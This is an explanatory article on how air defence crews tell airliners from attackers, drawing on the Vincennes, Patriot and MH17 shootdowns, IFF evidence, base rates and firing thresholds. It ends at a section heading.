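# Airliner shootdowns and the problem of telling threats from legitimate traffic

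## How air defences tell airliners from attackers

Military forces have shot down airliners since at least the 1930s, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because they mistook them for military aircraft. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes fired two SM-2 missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed about 290 people. On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran fired two Tor missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed 176. On the best evidence, each crew believed it was firing at a military target, although all three airliners were on scheduled flights. These cases raise the questions of what a crew can learn about an aircraft it sees only on a screen and how sure it must be before it fires.

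### From detection to firing

An air defence crew first detects an object, usually as a radar echo. The radar system then links successive echoes into a track, which represents one moving object and has an assigned number. The crew must then identify the track, deciding whether it is a threat or legitimate traffic, before anyone decides whether to fire.

In *Avoiding Fratricide*, the US Office of Technology Assessment (1993), then a research agency of Congress, found that very few attacks by forces on their own side came from mechanical failure alone. In almost all of them, somebody made a deliberate but mistaken decision, and the weapon went where the crew had aimed it. The Office concluded that correct information at any one step could have prevented most of these attacks.

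Air defences can lose track of an aircraft before they identify it. A long-range radar may follow an aircraft from takeoff at an enemy airfield, which is strong evidence of whose it is. But the radar can lose the aircraft if it flies behind a mountain. When an echo reappears, the radar cannot show whether it comes from the same aircraft, as the Office explained in a companion chapter, *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*.

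The crew also follows rules of engagement, which state when it may fire and whose permission it needs. Under these rules, some forces treat an unknown aircraft as friendly until they have evidence that it is hostile, and others do the reverse.

### The evidence and how it fails

An ordinary radar measures an object's position but reveals little about what the object is. A typical pulse lasts about a microsecond, which makes it about 300 metres long, and an aircraft much shorter than that appears as a blob. The Vincennes carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced radar and weapons system. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

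Closer analysis of the radar echo can distinguish aircraft better, because the spinning blades inside a jet engine's intake slightly shift the frequency of the returning signal. Fighters have smaller, faster fans than transports, so this shift should separate the two. However, the method needs a suitable viewing angle and identifies only the engine, which civilian and military aircraft can share, as the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport do.

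**Speed and climb.** Airliners and fighters overlap in speed for much of a flight. The 1988 investigators recorded Iranian F-14 fighters climbing at 250 knots and patrolling at 350 to 400 knots, while Flight 655 was climbing through 12,000 feet at about 380 knots. A steady climb is better evidence of an airliner, because an aircraft on an attack run will often descend, but it is not conclusive. Crowe argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked the ship.

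**Airway and flight plan.** Airliners keep to published corridors and timetables, which a crew can compare with a track's position and the time. Checking position ruled out little over the Persian Gulf in 1988, because 18 commercial routes covered at least half of the navigable water. An attacker could also fly along a corridor to hide. Timetables help only when the crew has them and the aircraft is punctual. The US task force first sent airline schedules to its ships on 28 June 1988, and five days later Flight 655 left 27 minutes late.

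**Transponder code.** A transponder is a device on an aircraft that answers a radar's interrogation with a code. The interrogator sends a pair of pulses at 1.03 gigahertz, and the gap between them determines which type of code the transponder sends back. A gap of five microseconds is for Mode II, a military code, and a gap of eight microseconds is for Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. The transponder replies at 1.09 gigahertz with a pattern of pulses in twelve time slots. Each slot either holds a pulse or is empty, so there are 2 to the power of 12, or 4,096, possible codes.

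A Mode III reply does not prove who sent it. Military aircraft carry the same equipment, and a hostile pilot can transmit a civil code or switch the transponder off. Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened US ships on 18 April 1988 sent no code. The interrogator matches replies to tracks by direction and distance, so it can also attach a reply to the wrong aircraft. Crowe thought the Vincennes might have picked up a Mode II reply from another aircraft and attached it to the airliner, but the military's review could not verify the signal's source.

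Identification friend or foe (IFF) is the general term for interrogation and reply by transponder. Secure military versions use encryption to prevent copying. In Mode 4, which the US military used from the 1960s, the interrogator sends up to 32 pulses of encrypted data, and a friendly transponder ignores any query without the right encryption. It answers a valid query with three pulses, sent after one of 16 possible delays. Its successor, Mode 5, is also only for military aircraft. According to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, Mode 5 includes a last interrogation before weapons release that seeks a reply even from a transponder on standby. The manufacturer RTX says US production of Mode 4 keys ended in June 2020, the same month as the order to convert to Mode 5.

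A valid encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the aircraft may be neutral, its transponder broken or the signal jammed. Airliners carry no encrypted IFF, so they never send an encrypted reply. Several military pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had switched off their IFF on entering enemy airspace in Vietnam because they feared it would reveal their position. The fault may also lie with the interrogating ship. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet and, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know that their IFF was not working.

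An air defence crew can challenge an aircraft by radio, asking it to identify itself or turn away. This works only if the pilots are listening on the right frequency and realise the call is for them. US ships in the Gulf used two distress frequencies, one of which was military and in a band that airliners did not normally use. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), written for the US Navy's history office, notes that the Vincennes made no calls on air traffic control frequencies. An airliner's crew, busy with controllers on a short flight, might not hear a warning or might not realise it was meant for them.

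Answering a warship's challenge could also be dangerous. On 8 June 1988 the frigate USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilots acknowledged, turned as the ship directed, and at once nearly collided with another civil aircraft. Dubai's controllers protested, and the US embassy apologised.

**Radar emissions.** Military radars transmit at characteristic frequencies and pulse rates, which a ship can detect without transmitting. A fighter radar signal is strong evidence that the aircraft is a fighter. The absence of a signal is harder to interpret, because a pilot can leave the radar off and some missiles don't need it. Iran had Maverick missiles, which use television guidance and don't require the launching aircraft to illuminate the target with radar.

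Two American officers interpreted the lack of fighter emissions from Flight 655 differently. Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides pointed his ship's missile radar at the aircraft, which would probably have provoked a reaction from a fighter with a radar warning receiver. He saw no reaction. Cox writes that Carlson judged the aircraft to be an airliner because of this, the lack of fighter emissions and its steady climb. Crowe, reviewing the investigation in August 1988, listed the lack of definitive emissions among the problems that the captain of the Vincennes could neither control nor discount. Carlson's interpretation was better, because fighters sometimes transmit on such frequencies and airliners never do, but the lack of emissions only made an airliner more likely.

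Combining tests should reduce error. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, by the Office of Technology Assessment, gives the example of two systems that each wrongly classify 10% of friendly aircraft as hostile. If a crew treats an aircraft as hostile only when both systems do, the error falls to 10% of 10%, or 1%. This is true only if the systems fail independently, and the Office warned that they might not, because battle damage can both change an aircraft's appearance on radar and disable its transponder. Several officers repeating the same mistaken report also count as only one test.

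### Defending a ship and defending an airspace

How much of this evidence a crew needs depends on what else is in the sky. Point defence uses short-range weapons to protect one ship or site from incoming weapons, often automatically. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, for example, can search, track and fire without an operator's command. An automatic gun has only seconds to act against a missile. On the open sea, far from any airway, it can rely heavily on speed and course because almost anything fast and inbound is a weapon.

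*Avoiding Fratricide*, a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, uses the term more broadly, for the defence of any single asset of great value, with the aircraft carrier as its example. One attacker that gets through can disable a carrier, so during hostilities the defenders assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it shows that it is friendly or at least harmless. Returning pilots know this rule and carry encrypted IFF to satisfy it.

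Defenders of a large area, by contrast, assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had positive evidence that it was hostile. They did so because if one layer of defence let an intruder pass, another could still stop it, and because no single target mattered as much as a carrier. NATO, for example, planned to meet Soviet aircraft over Europe with interceptors, then belts of missiles, then more fighters in the rear, and finally short-range weapons around the most valuable sites.

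These assumptions lead to different equipment. A carrier's defenders presume that an unknown aircraft is hostile, so they want a system that proves an aircraft is friendly. An interceptor pilot over a crowded battlefield wants one that proves an aircraft is hostile. The carrier's approach suits airliners badly, because no airliner carries the one proof that the defenders fully trust. The defenders are left with a civil code that anyone can copy, a radio call that may not reach the cockpit, and behaviour that a fighter can imitate.

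### What an alarm is worth

The mix of traffic also affects how often alarms are correct, even when the crew is very accurate. A false positive is a legitimate object that the crew judges to be a threat. A miss is a threat that it judges to be legitimate or does not notice. A crew that hears an alarm needs to know the precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends on both the quality of the test and the base rate, which is the share of all observed objects that are really threats.

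Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the connection. Write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate (the share of hostile tracks that raise an alarm) and f for the false-positive rate (the share of legitimate tracks that do). Then:

precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the number of correct alarms, and the denominator is the number of all alarms. As an example, a test with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-positive rate could be applied to 100,000 tracks in two different skies.

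| | 1 hostile in 1,000 | 1 hostile in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 100 | 50,000 |
| Legitimate tracks | 99,900 | 50,000 |
| Correct alarms | 99 | 49,500 |
| False positives | 999 | 500 |
| Precision | 9% | 99% |

The equipment and the operators are the same in both columns. The crew can nearly always trust an alarm when half the tracks are hostile, but when only one in a thousand is, ten of every eleven alarms are false. This is because there are so many legitimate tracks that even a rare mistake happens often. If a second, independent test of the same quality also flagged a track, the chance that it was hostile would rise from 9% to about 91%.

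The Gulf in 1988 was much closer to the first column. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in the week ending 13 July, so a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 18 false alarms a week. According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, the most recent confirmed Iranian Air Force attack on shipping was on 2 February, five months before the shootdown.

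The best objection to quoting the base rate for a whole region is that a crew has to judge one aircraft in specific circumstances. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters shared with airliners, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats and after intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Crowe defended the captain's decision largely on these grounds. These circumstances did make an attack more likely, but the airfield had ten civilian flights scheduled that day, and the investigators listed about eight F-14 patrols from it over the preceding week. A departing aircraft was still more likely to be an airliner than an F-14, and even an F-14 might only have been on patrol.

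The rest depends on how well the evidence separates attackers from airliners. The strength of the evidence is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 99 for the test in the table. Much of what a crew observes is far weaker evidence. The Vincennes had moved to within a mile of the centre of the airway, so an airliner on its normal route would fly almost straight at the ship, just as an attacker would. If one departure in ten were hostile, and hostile aircraft were twice as likely as airliners to behave as this aircraft did, the probability of an attack would be about 18%.

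### When to fire

Whether 18% is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile after the crew has weighed all the evidence. Firing is a mistake if the track is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong shot. Holding fire is a mistake if the track is hostile, so its expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. Firing is the better choice when:

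p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong shot

Rearranging the terms gives the firing threshold:

p > cost of a wrong shot / (cost of a wrong shot + cost of a miss)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If only deaths count, it depends on how many people each mistake would kill. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft killed 37 American sailors in a missile strike on the frigate USS Stark. Weighing a similar strike against the loss of an airliner with 290 people aboard gives a threshold of 290 / 327, or about 89%. If the strike would sink a ship and kill all 400 people aboard, the threshold falls to 42%. These figures are rough because they leave out the value of the ship and the risk of a wider war, but 18% would not justify a shot in either case.

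The crew may give its own lives more weight than an outsider would, because the danger to itself is immediate and the deaths of strangers are hypothetical as long as it believes that the aircraft is a fighter. If it gives a passenger's life a tenth of the weight of a sailor's, the threshold in the Stark example falls from the impartial 89% to 44%. If it counts only its own losses, the threshold is zero, and any chance of an attack is reason enough to fire. Few crews are that indifferent, but orders can also lower the threshold. Under the rules of engagement in the Gulf, a commanding officer's primary responsibility was to defend his ship against attack or the threat of imminent attack.

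*Avoiding Fratricide*, from the Office of Technology Assessment, also charts this tendency. The more danger a shooter senses, the less confident he needs to be that a target is hostile before he fires. Evidence from air defence exercises fits this pattern. Crews of the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors, although their targets were closest. A crew with a Vulcan gun cannot engage a jet until it is almost overhead, when the choice feels like one between the aircraft's survival and the crew's.

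The threshold for firing also depends on how much time the crew has left. While an aircraft is far away, holding fire carries little risk because the crew can look again and shoot later, so they should require near certainty that it is hostile. As the aircraft comes within range to release a weapon, they can no longer wait, and holding fire means failing to stop it if it is an attacker. The threshold therefore falls in those last minutes, whether or not the evidence has improved.

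Even so, a single alarm in a crowded sky is seldom enough to justify firing. Where one track in a thousand is hostile, an alarm from the 99% test has only a 9% chance of being correct. Firing on it makes sense only if letting an attacker through would do about ten times as much harm as a wrong shot. If the wrong shot would kill 290 people on an airliner, the attacker would have to kill about 2,900. Where half the tracks are hostile, the same alarm would justify firing even if a wrong shot did almost a hundred times as much harm as letting an attacker through.

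## Better displays and more automation, 1988 to 2003

When the Vincennes shot down Flight 655 in July 1988, the ship's computers showed the airliner climbing, but many sailors in the control room believed it was descending. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the stress of the gun battle, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might explain much of this mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, his team recommended better Aegis display screens, better training and a psychological profile for sailors who would serve in dangerous waters full of civilians. Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci approved the recommendations in August 1988. He said the Navy would modify the displays and test Aegis operators psychologically, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

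In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway (1992) compared the ship's recorded data with what witnesses remembered. She concluded that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought and that the crew had confused the airliner with another aircraft, partly because of the way the ship's systems numbered tracks. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, gave the same explanation when she interviewed him. Memories collected after a shootdown are weak data for such a comparison, but the disagreement mattered in practice because teaching sailors to withstand stress does little good if their equipment lets them confuse two tracks.

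### The TADMUS experiments

The US Navy's main research response was the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme, or TADMUS. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, traced the programme to two opposite mistakes. The captain of the Stark had held fire against an aircraft that then attacked, and the captain of the Vincennes had fired on an airliner. Making crews more cautious would have made the second mistake less likely but the first more likely, so the researchers looked for ways to help officers judge better.

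By one estimate, an officer with complete information would use about twelve variables to judge what an aircraft was and what it intended. Two or three of these are seldom enough. For example, officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but many aircraft, both hostile and harmless, fly between those altitudes.

In baseline tests, experienced officers used the Navy's existing displays in a simulator with six workstations, which Hutchins and Kowalski described in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. Officers recalled track 7033 as 7003, or remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one. They attached past events to the wrong track, and some kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. Fogarty and Dotterway had between them described both kinds of error, so a display that required officers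 to remember less might help whichever of them was right.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues built a prototype of such a display, which they described in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996). They chose not to automate the decision. The prototype presented data the ship already had, with as much of it as possible in pictures. One panel plotted a track's altitude and distance over time, so an officer could see a climb instead of remembering a series of numbers. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it.

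Eight teams of expert naval officers tried the prototype. Each team was built around a commanding officer and the tactical action officer who advises him. Every team ran four simulated peacekeeping missions, two with the prototype and two with only the existing displays, and the researchers varied the order between teams. The missions included many ambiguous tracks in a short time. The researchers asked each team at set times which tracks mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts.

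With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks at the early and middle checks. They did no better at the late check, perhaps because the threats had become obvious by then. They were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time reading sensor data to one another. The prototype made no difference to how many tracks they warned or illuminated with radar.

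This is good evidence that a clearer display helps experienced officers notice threats sooner, but much weaker evidence that it would save an airliner. Faster defence against real attackers addresses the Stark's mistake. Morrison and colleagues did not report how often officers shot at neutral aircraft, and with only 32 runs, the experiment could hardly have measured such a rare mistake anyway. They argued that the panel of evidence would prevent such shots, but based this only on the panel's design and the officers' high ratings of it.

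The programme also developed training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes preparations by 1999 to compare eight ordinary six-person teams with eight that had both the new display and about five and a half hours of extra instruction. Instructors could pause a replay at the hardest moments. One of these arose from the rules for the Persian Gulf, which required a crew to check that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. By then the aircraft was often close enough to release a weapon, a conflict that a display can make clear but cannot resolve.

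### Patriot's automatic mode

The Navy's researchers had left classification to officers, but the US Army was letting a computer do more of it in Patriot, a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. An operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley traced Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He thought near-total automation suited Safeguard, whose only purpose was to fight the opening minutes of a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and tracks are much easier to misclassify.

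When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to engage Iraqi Scud missiles too quickly for a person to handle each step. Hawley wrote that the Army was too pleased with the results. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 he drafted a paper about the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

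### A Tornado taken for a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on a radar's transmissions, was coming straight at it.

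The computer applied this label to a track if its flight profile fell within certain limits and it sent no IFF reply. The limits were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado fell within them as it began its descent. Broad limits make the system less likely to miss an unexpected type of missile, but they also produce more false positives. The Board thought the limits should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

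A reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, would still have prevented the classification. Ground staff had tested the system before the engines started, but the Board found no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Procedures existed for flying home with a broken IFF, but the crew did not know they needed them.

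The battery could also have interrogated the Tornado in Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but nobody had loaded the codes. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would have helped only if the fault had left Mode 1 working.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that data links would have provided. The Board thought that a crew with this picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

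The crew had about a minute to decide, and it followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. If it had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft. But the Army had taught its crews to engage early and trust the system. The crews had practised against generic threats and had little training in spotting false alarms.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to the Pentagon's news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The accident would not have happened without that failure, but the classification rule also put too much weight on a missing reply. The RAF Board's broader account is more convincing because it also explains why one broken component was enough to kill two people.

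### Missiles that hit aircraft nobody had chosen

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a person to take a second look before Patriot fired, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. On 2 April a battalion's tactical director saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. Hawley wrote that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode.

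The supposed ballistic missile was a false track created by electromagnetic interference between radars. As the Patriot interceptor neared the missile's expected position, it switched on its seeker and detected a US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had been returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly. Hawley doubted that the launch crew knew it had engaged an aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, instead described the aircraft itself as misclassified. If Hawley is right, neither the crew nor the computer classified the F/A-18 at all, so a better rule for telling jets from missiles would not have prevented the shootdown.

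A stray missile from an exercise had already brought down an airliner. On 4 October 2001 Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk, fell into the Black Sea with 78 people aboard. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, the Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in several former Soviet states, found that Ukrainian forces training in Crimea had launched an S-200 missile, which tracked the airliner with the help of the system's radar and exploded beside it. The airliner was at about 11,100 metres on an international route.

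The Ukrainian military at first denied involvement, but nine days later the defence minister acknowledged it and apologised. Ukrainian courts later held that the evidence did not make the defence ministry legally liable. Nobody had mistaken Flight 1812 for an attacker, so better identification before launch could have prevented the accident only if it also kept the missile away from other traffic. Clearing the airspace around an exercise is an easier way to do that.

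### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

In the 30 days of major combat in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, and Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That is a little over 4,500 sorties per missile. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. With about 60 Patriot batteries in the region, the board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very unlikely failure could kill someone.

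Let q be the probability that a single observation leads to a mistaken shot, and n the number of observations. If the observations are independent, then:

chance of at least one mistaken shot = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose that each of the 60 batteries observed each of the 41,000 flights once, so that n, the number of observations, is 2.46 million. If q, the chance of a mistaken shot per observation, is one in a million, the expected number of mistaken shots is about 2.5, and the chance of at least one is about 91%. If q is one in ten million, the chance of at least one is still 22%.

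These numbers are only illustrative. No battery saw every flight, and a battery could observe the same aircraft many times. The observations were also not independent, because a Tornado with a dead transponder would not answer any battery that interrogated it. If mistakes cluster like this, the chance of at least one mistake is lower, although the expected number stays the same.

Patriot actually shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, which made it extremely reliable by that measure. But those two aircraft were a large share of its eleven engagements, because there were so few enemy missiles to shoot at.

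Patriot did well against those missiles. The U.S. Army (2004) claimed nine successful intercepts out of nine, while the Defense Science Board counted eight and judged the ninth probable. The Board found three weaknesses behind the attacks on friendly forces, which also included an American aircraft firing on a Patriot battery:

- Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that this had never led to a lasting repair.
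- Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not reliably share or match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, and the war brought few missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft.

It recommended repairing Mode 4, improving the links between systems and giving operators more control. It also suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft.

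### Human misperception and rules written beforehand

The Vincennes is the strongest case for automation. Time's sources for *Blaming Men, Not Machines* said that sailors had misread the radar data and passed faulty information to their captain. A computer comparing successive altitudes would have detected that the airliner was climbing, even during a frightening gun battle. Patriot's success against ballistic missiles also shows that machines can do work that people are too slow to do.

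In the Tornado shootdown, however, the battery crew correctly read a screen that was wrong, because designers had set the limits for anti-radiation missiles too broadly. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, concluded that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. Automation had moved the mistake from a crew with a minute to decide to designers who had far more time but did not know which aircraft would be flying near the battery.

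Engineers can test an automated rule before a war and correct it for every battery at once, which they cannot do with a frightened operator's perception. But a bad rule also reaches every battery that uses it, and a test with only enemy targets cannot measure false positives. In its postwar assessment of Patriot, DOT&E wrote that proper evaluation needed simulated targets of realistic types and numbers, including friendly aircraft.

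A badly written rule therefore explains the Tornado shootdown better than human misperception does, but neither fully explains the F/A-18 shootdown, in which a person misunderstood how the computer would respond to an order. Automation had changed the operators' task from judging aircraft to supervising a computer, which led to different errors.

Hawley thought people are very poor at this task. They must stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, then quickly understand a situation the computer has been handling. An Army general described the problem to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Long periods without a failure also encourage operators to stop checking. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

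Hawley had predicted this sort of trouble in 1992, so he had some stake in being proved right. But the RAF Board had also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system, and the Defense Science Board made a similar point.

His doubts about supervision complicate the Defense Science Board's advice to give operators more control. A veto helps only if the operator has the time, information and skill to use it. The standby order had added a human check, which failed. After the second shootdown, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another mistaken shot less likely, but it often left too little time to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to engage, so the delay caused no losses.

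Hawley considered automation necessary against a large missile attack and did not want the Army to abandon it. He wanted crews to learn from experience when to trust the system, practise on difficult cases and stay in the job long enough to become expert. The Army began teaching crews that Patriot could be wrong and how to question its classifications, but it did not lengthen their training much. In 2017 he wrote that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

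## Malaysia Airlines 17, July 2014

The crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine had one vehicle from a Buk, a Soviet-designed missile system that normally uses eleven. It was missing far more than the Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado in 2003, which lacked its communications equipment. No investigation has established who was in the Buk vehicle or what they saw on their screen, so the evidence about their decision comes mainly from what the launcher could do, what was flying above it and how it got there.

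### What a Buk launcher can see by itself

The eleven vehicles are a command post, a search radar, six launchers with their own radars, and three vehicles that carry, load and launch more missiles. The Dutch government described this arrangement to the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025). In a complete system, the search radar scans the sky and officers in the command post assign targets to the launchers. A launcher then keeps its radar pointed at the target, and the missile steers towards the reflected signal.

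Because it has this radar, a launcher can also work alone. It can find, follow and hit an aircraft at heights of up to about 24 kilometres. It can still recognise military aircraft from its own side, but it classifies every other aircraft, including airliners, as a "foe". A crew working alone lacks the search radar's wider view and a command post that could check a track against other information, such as a report from air traffic control.

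The "foe" label therefore means only that the aircraft has not identified itself as friendly. Excluding friendly aircraft, every enemy aircraft and every airliner gets the label. In Bayes' rule, the hit rate and the false-positive rate are then both 1, so the precision equals the base rate. A crew that relied on the label alone would be right no more often than if it chose targets at random from the non-friendly aircraft.

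Russia did not contest this account of the launcher, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted it. Evidence from only one side deserves some caution, but the Russian state owns Almaz-Antey, which designs and makes the Buk, so Russia could easily have corrected a mistake.

### From the border to the field

Separatists of the self-declared Donetsk People's Republic had been fighting the Ukrainian army since April 2014. From the end of that month, Ukraine lost military aircraft increasingly often, at first to short-range weapons. The separatists' shoulder-fired missiles could reach about six kilometres. In its submissions to the European Court of Human Rights (2022), Ukraine said that separatists had shot down a military transport on its approach to Luhansk airport on 14 June, killing 49 people.

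Two losses in July pointed to more powerful weapons. Both appear in *MH17 Crash*, a summary by the Dutch Safety Board, the independent body to which Ukraine delegated the investigation. On 14 July Ukraine lost an Antonov An-26 transport, which it said was flying at 6,200 to 6,500 metres. Two days later it lost a Sukhoi Su-25 jet, which it said was flying at 6,250 metres.

According to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the separatists took heavy losses on 16 July and could not defend themselves properly against air strikes. They had wanted better anti-aircraft weapons for some time, and that night their fighters brought a Buk launcher across the border from Russia.

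On 17 July a truck carried the launcher east from Donetsk through Makiivka, Zuhres and Torez to Snizhne. People along the route filmed and photographed it, and one video shows four missiles on board. Ukraine's security service intercepted phone calls that morning in which separatists discussed a Buk bound for "Pervomaiske". South of Snizhne the launcher continued on its own tracks to a farm field near the village of Pervomaiskyi. The separatists were fighting there to open a corridor to the Russian border.

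The crew may have spent very little time in position before it fired. In its closing arguments, the Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2021) cited a witness at a separatist checkpoint who saw the launcher drive past and, by their own estimate, heard an explosion five or six minutes later. A second witness also remembered a short interval.

Flight 17 was then about 34 kilometres to the north-west, flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors put the missile's flight time at about 32 seconds. The warhead exploded at 13:20:03 Coordinated Universal Time, or 16:20 in Ukraine, so the launch must have been at about 13:19:31. At 13:19:49, while the missile was in the air, a Ukrainian air traffic controller cleared the airliner to fly directly to its next waypoint, and a pilot confirmed the instruction seven seconds later.

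The missile approached almost head-on and exploded above and to the left of the cockpit. The three crew members inside died at once, and the aircraft broke apart. All 283 passengers and 15 crew died.

Separatist fighters celebrated at a crossroads near the field. One of them, known in court as M58, later testified that everyone there, including the commanders, had said the missile had hit a military transport. A local commander drove to the crash site and returned about an hour later, looking grim, and said it was not a military aircraft. By early the next morning the launcher was in Luhansk on its way back to Russia, with one missile missing.

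### The traffic overhead

Ukrainian and Russian radar data showed three other airliners in the area. The nearest was 33 kilometres from Flight 17, more than two minutes' flying at the airliner's speed of about 900 kilometres an hour, so the missile crew did not have to pick out one echo from many close together.

The Dutch Safety Board concluded that no military aircraft was within 30 kilometres of the airliner. Its data had gaps because Ukraine's primary radar was not working that day and its secondary radar showed only aircraft whose transponders replied. Russia supplied a video of a controller's screen but had not kept the underlying data. Still, nothing in either country's images suggests that the missile crew aimed at a military aircraft and hit the airliner instead.

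The Dutch Safety Board found that 61 operators from 32 countries sent flights through the airspace over eastern Ukraine from 14 to 17 July. On the day of the crash, 160 airliners crossed it before Ukraine closed it, an average of at least one every nine minutes.

With so many airliners in the area, the "foe" label was weak evidence that an aircraft was military. If ten Ukrainian military aircraft had flown through the same area that day, a lone launcher would have labelled 170 aircraft as foes, and only 10 of them (about 6%) would have been military.

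The threshold for firing was much higher than this. If a wrong shot would kill 298 people and a military aircraft left alone would go on to kill 30, firing would make sense only if the probability that the aircraft was military exceeded 298 / 328, or about 91%. The label alone would have implied that probability only if Ukraine had flown about 1,600 military flights in the area that day. The assumed numbers are rough, but no plausible change to them would bring the probability based on the label close to the threshold.

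The crew also had less reason to hurry than the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery. Flight 17 was flying level at 10 kilometres, and there is no evidence that it appeared to be attacking the launcher. On a direct course it would have taken more than two minutes to pass overhead. The crew might have lost the chance to shoot by waiting, but waiting would not obviously have put them in danger.

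### Why the airspace was open at 10 kilometres

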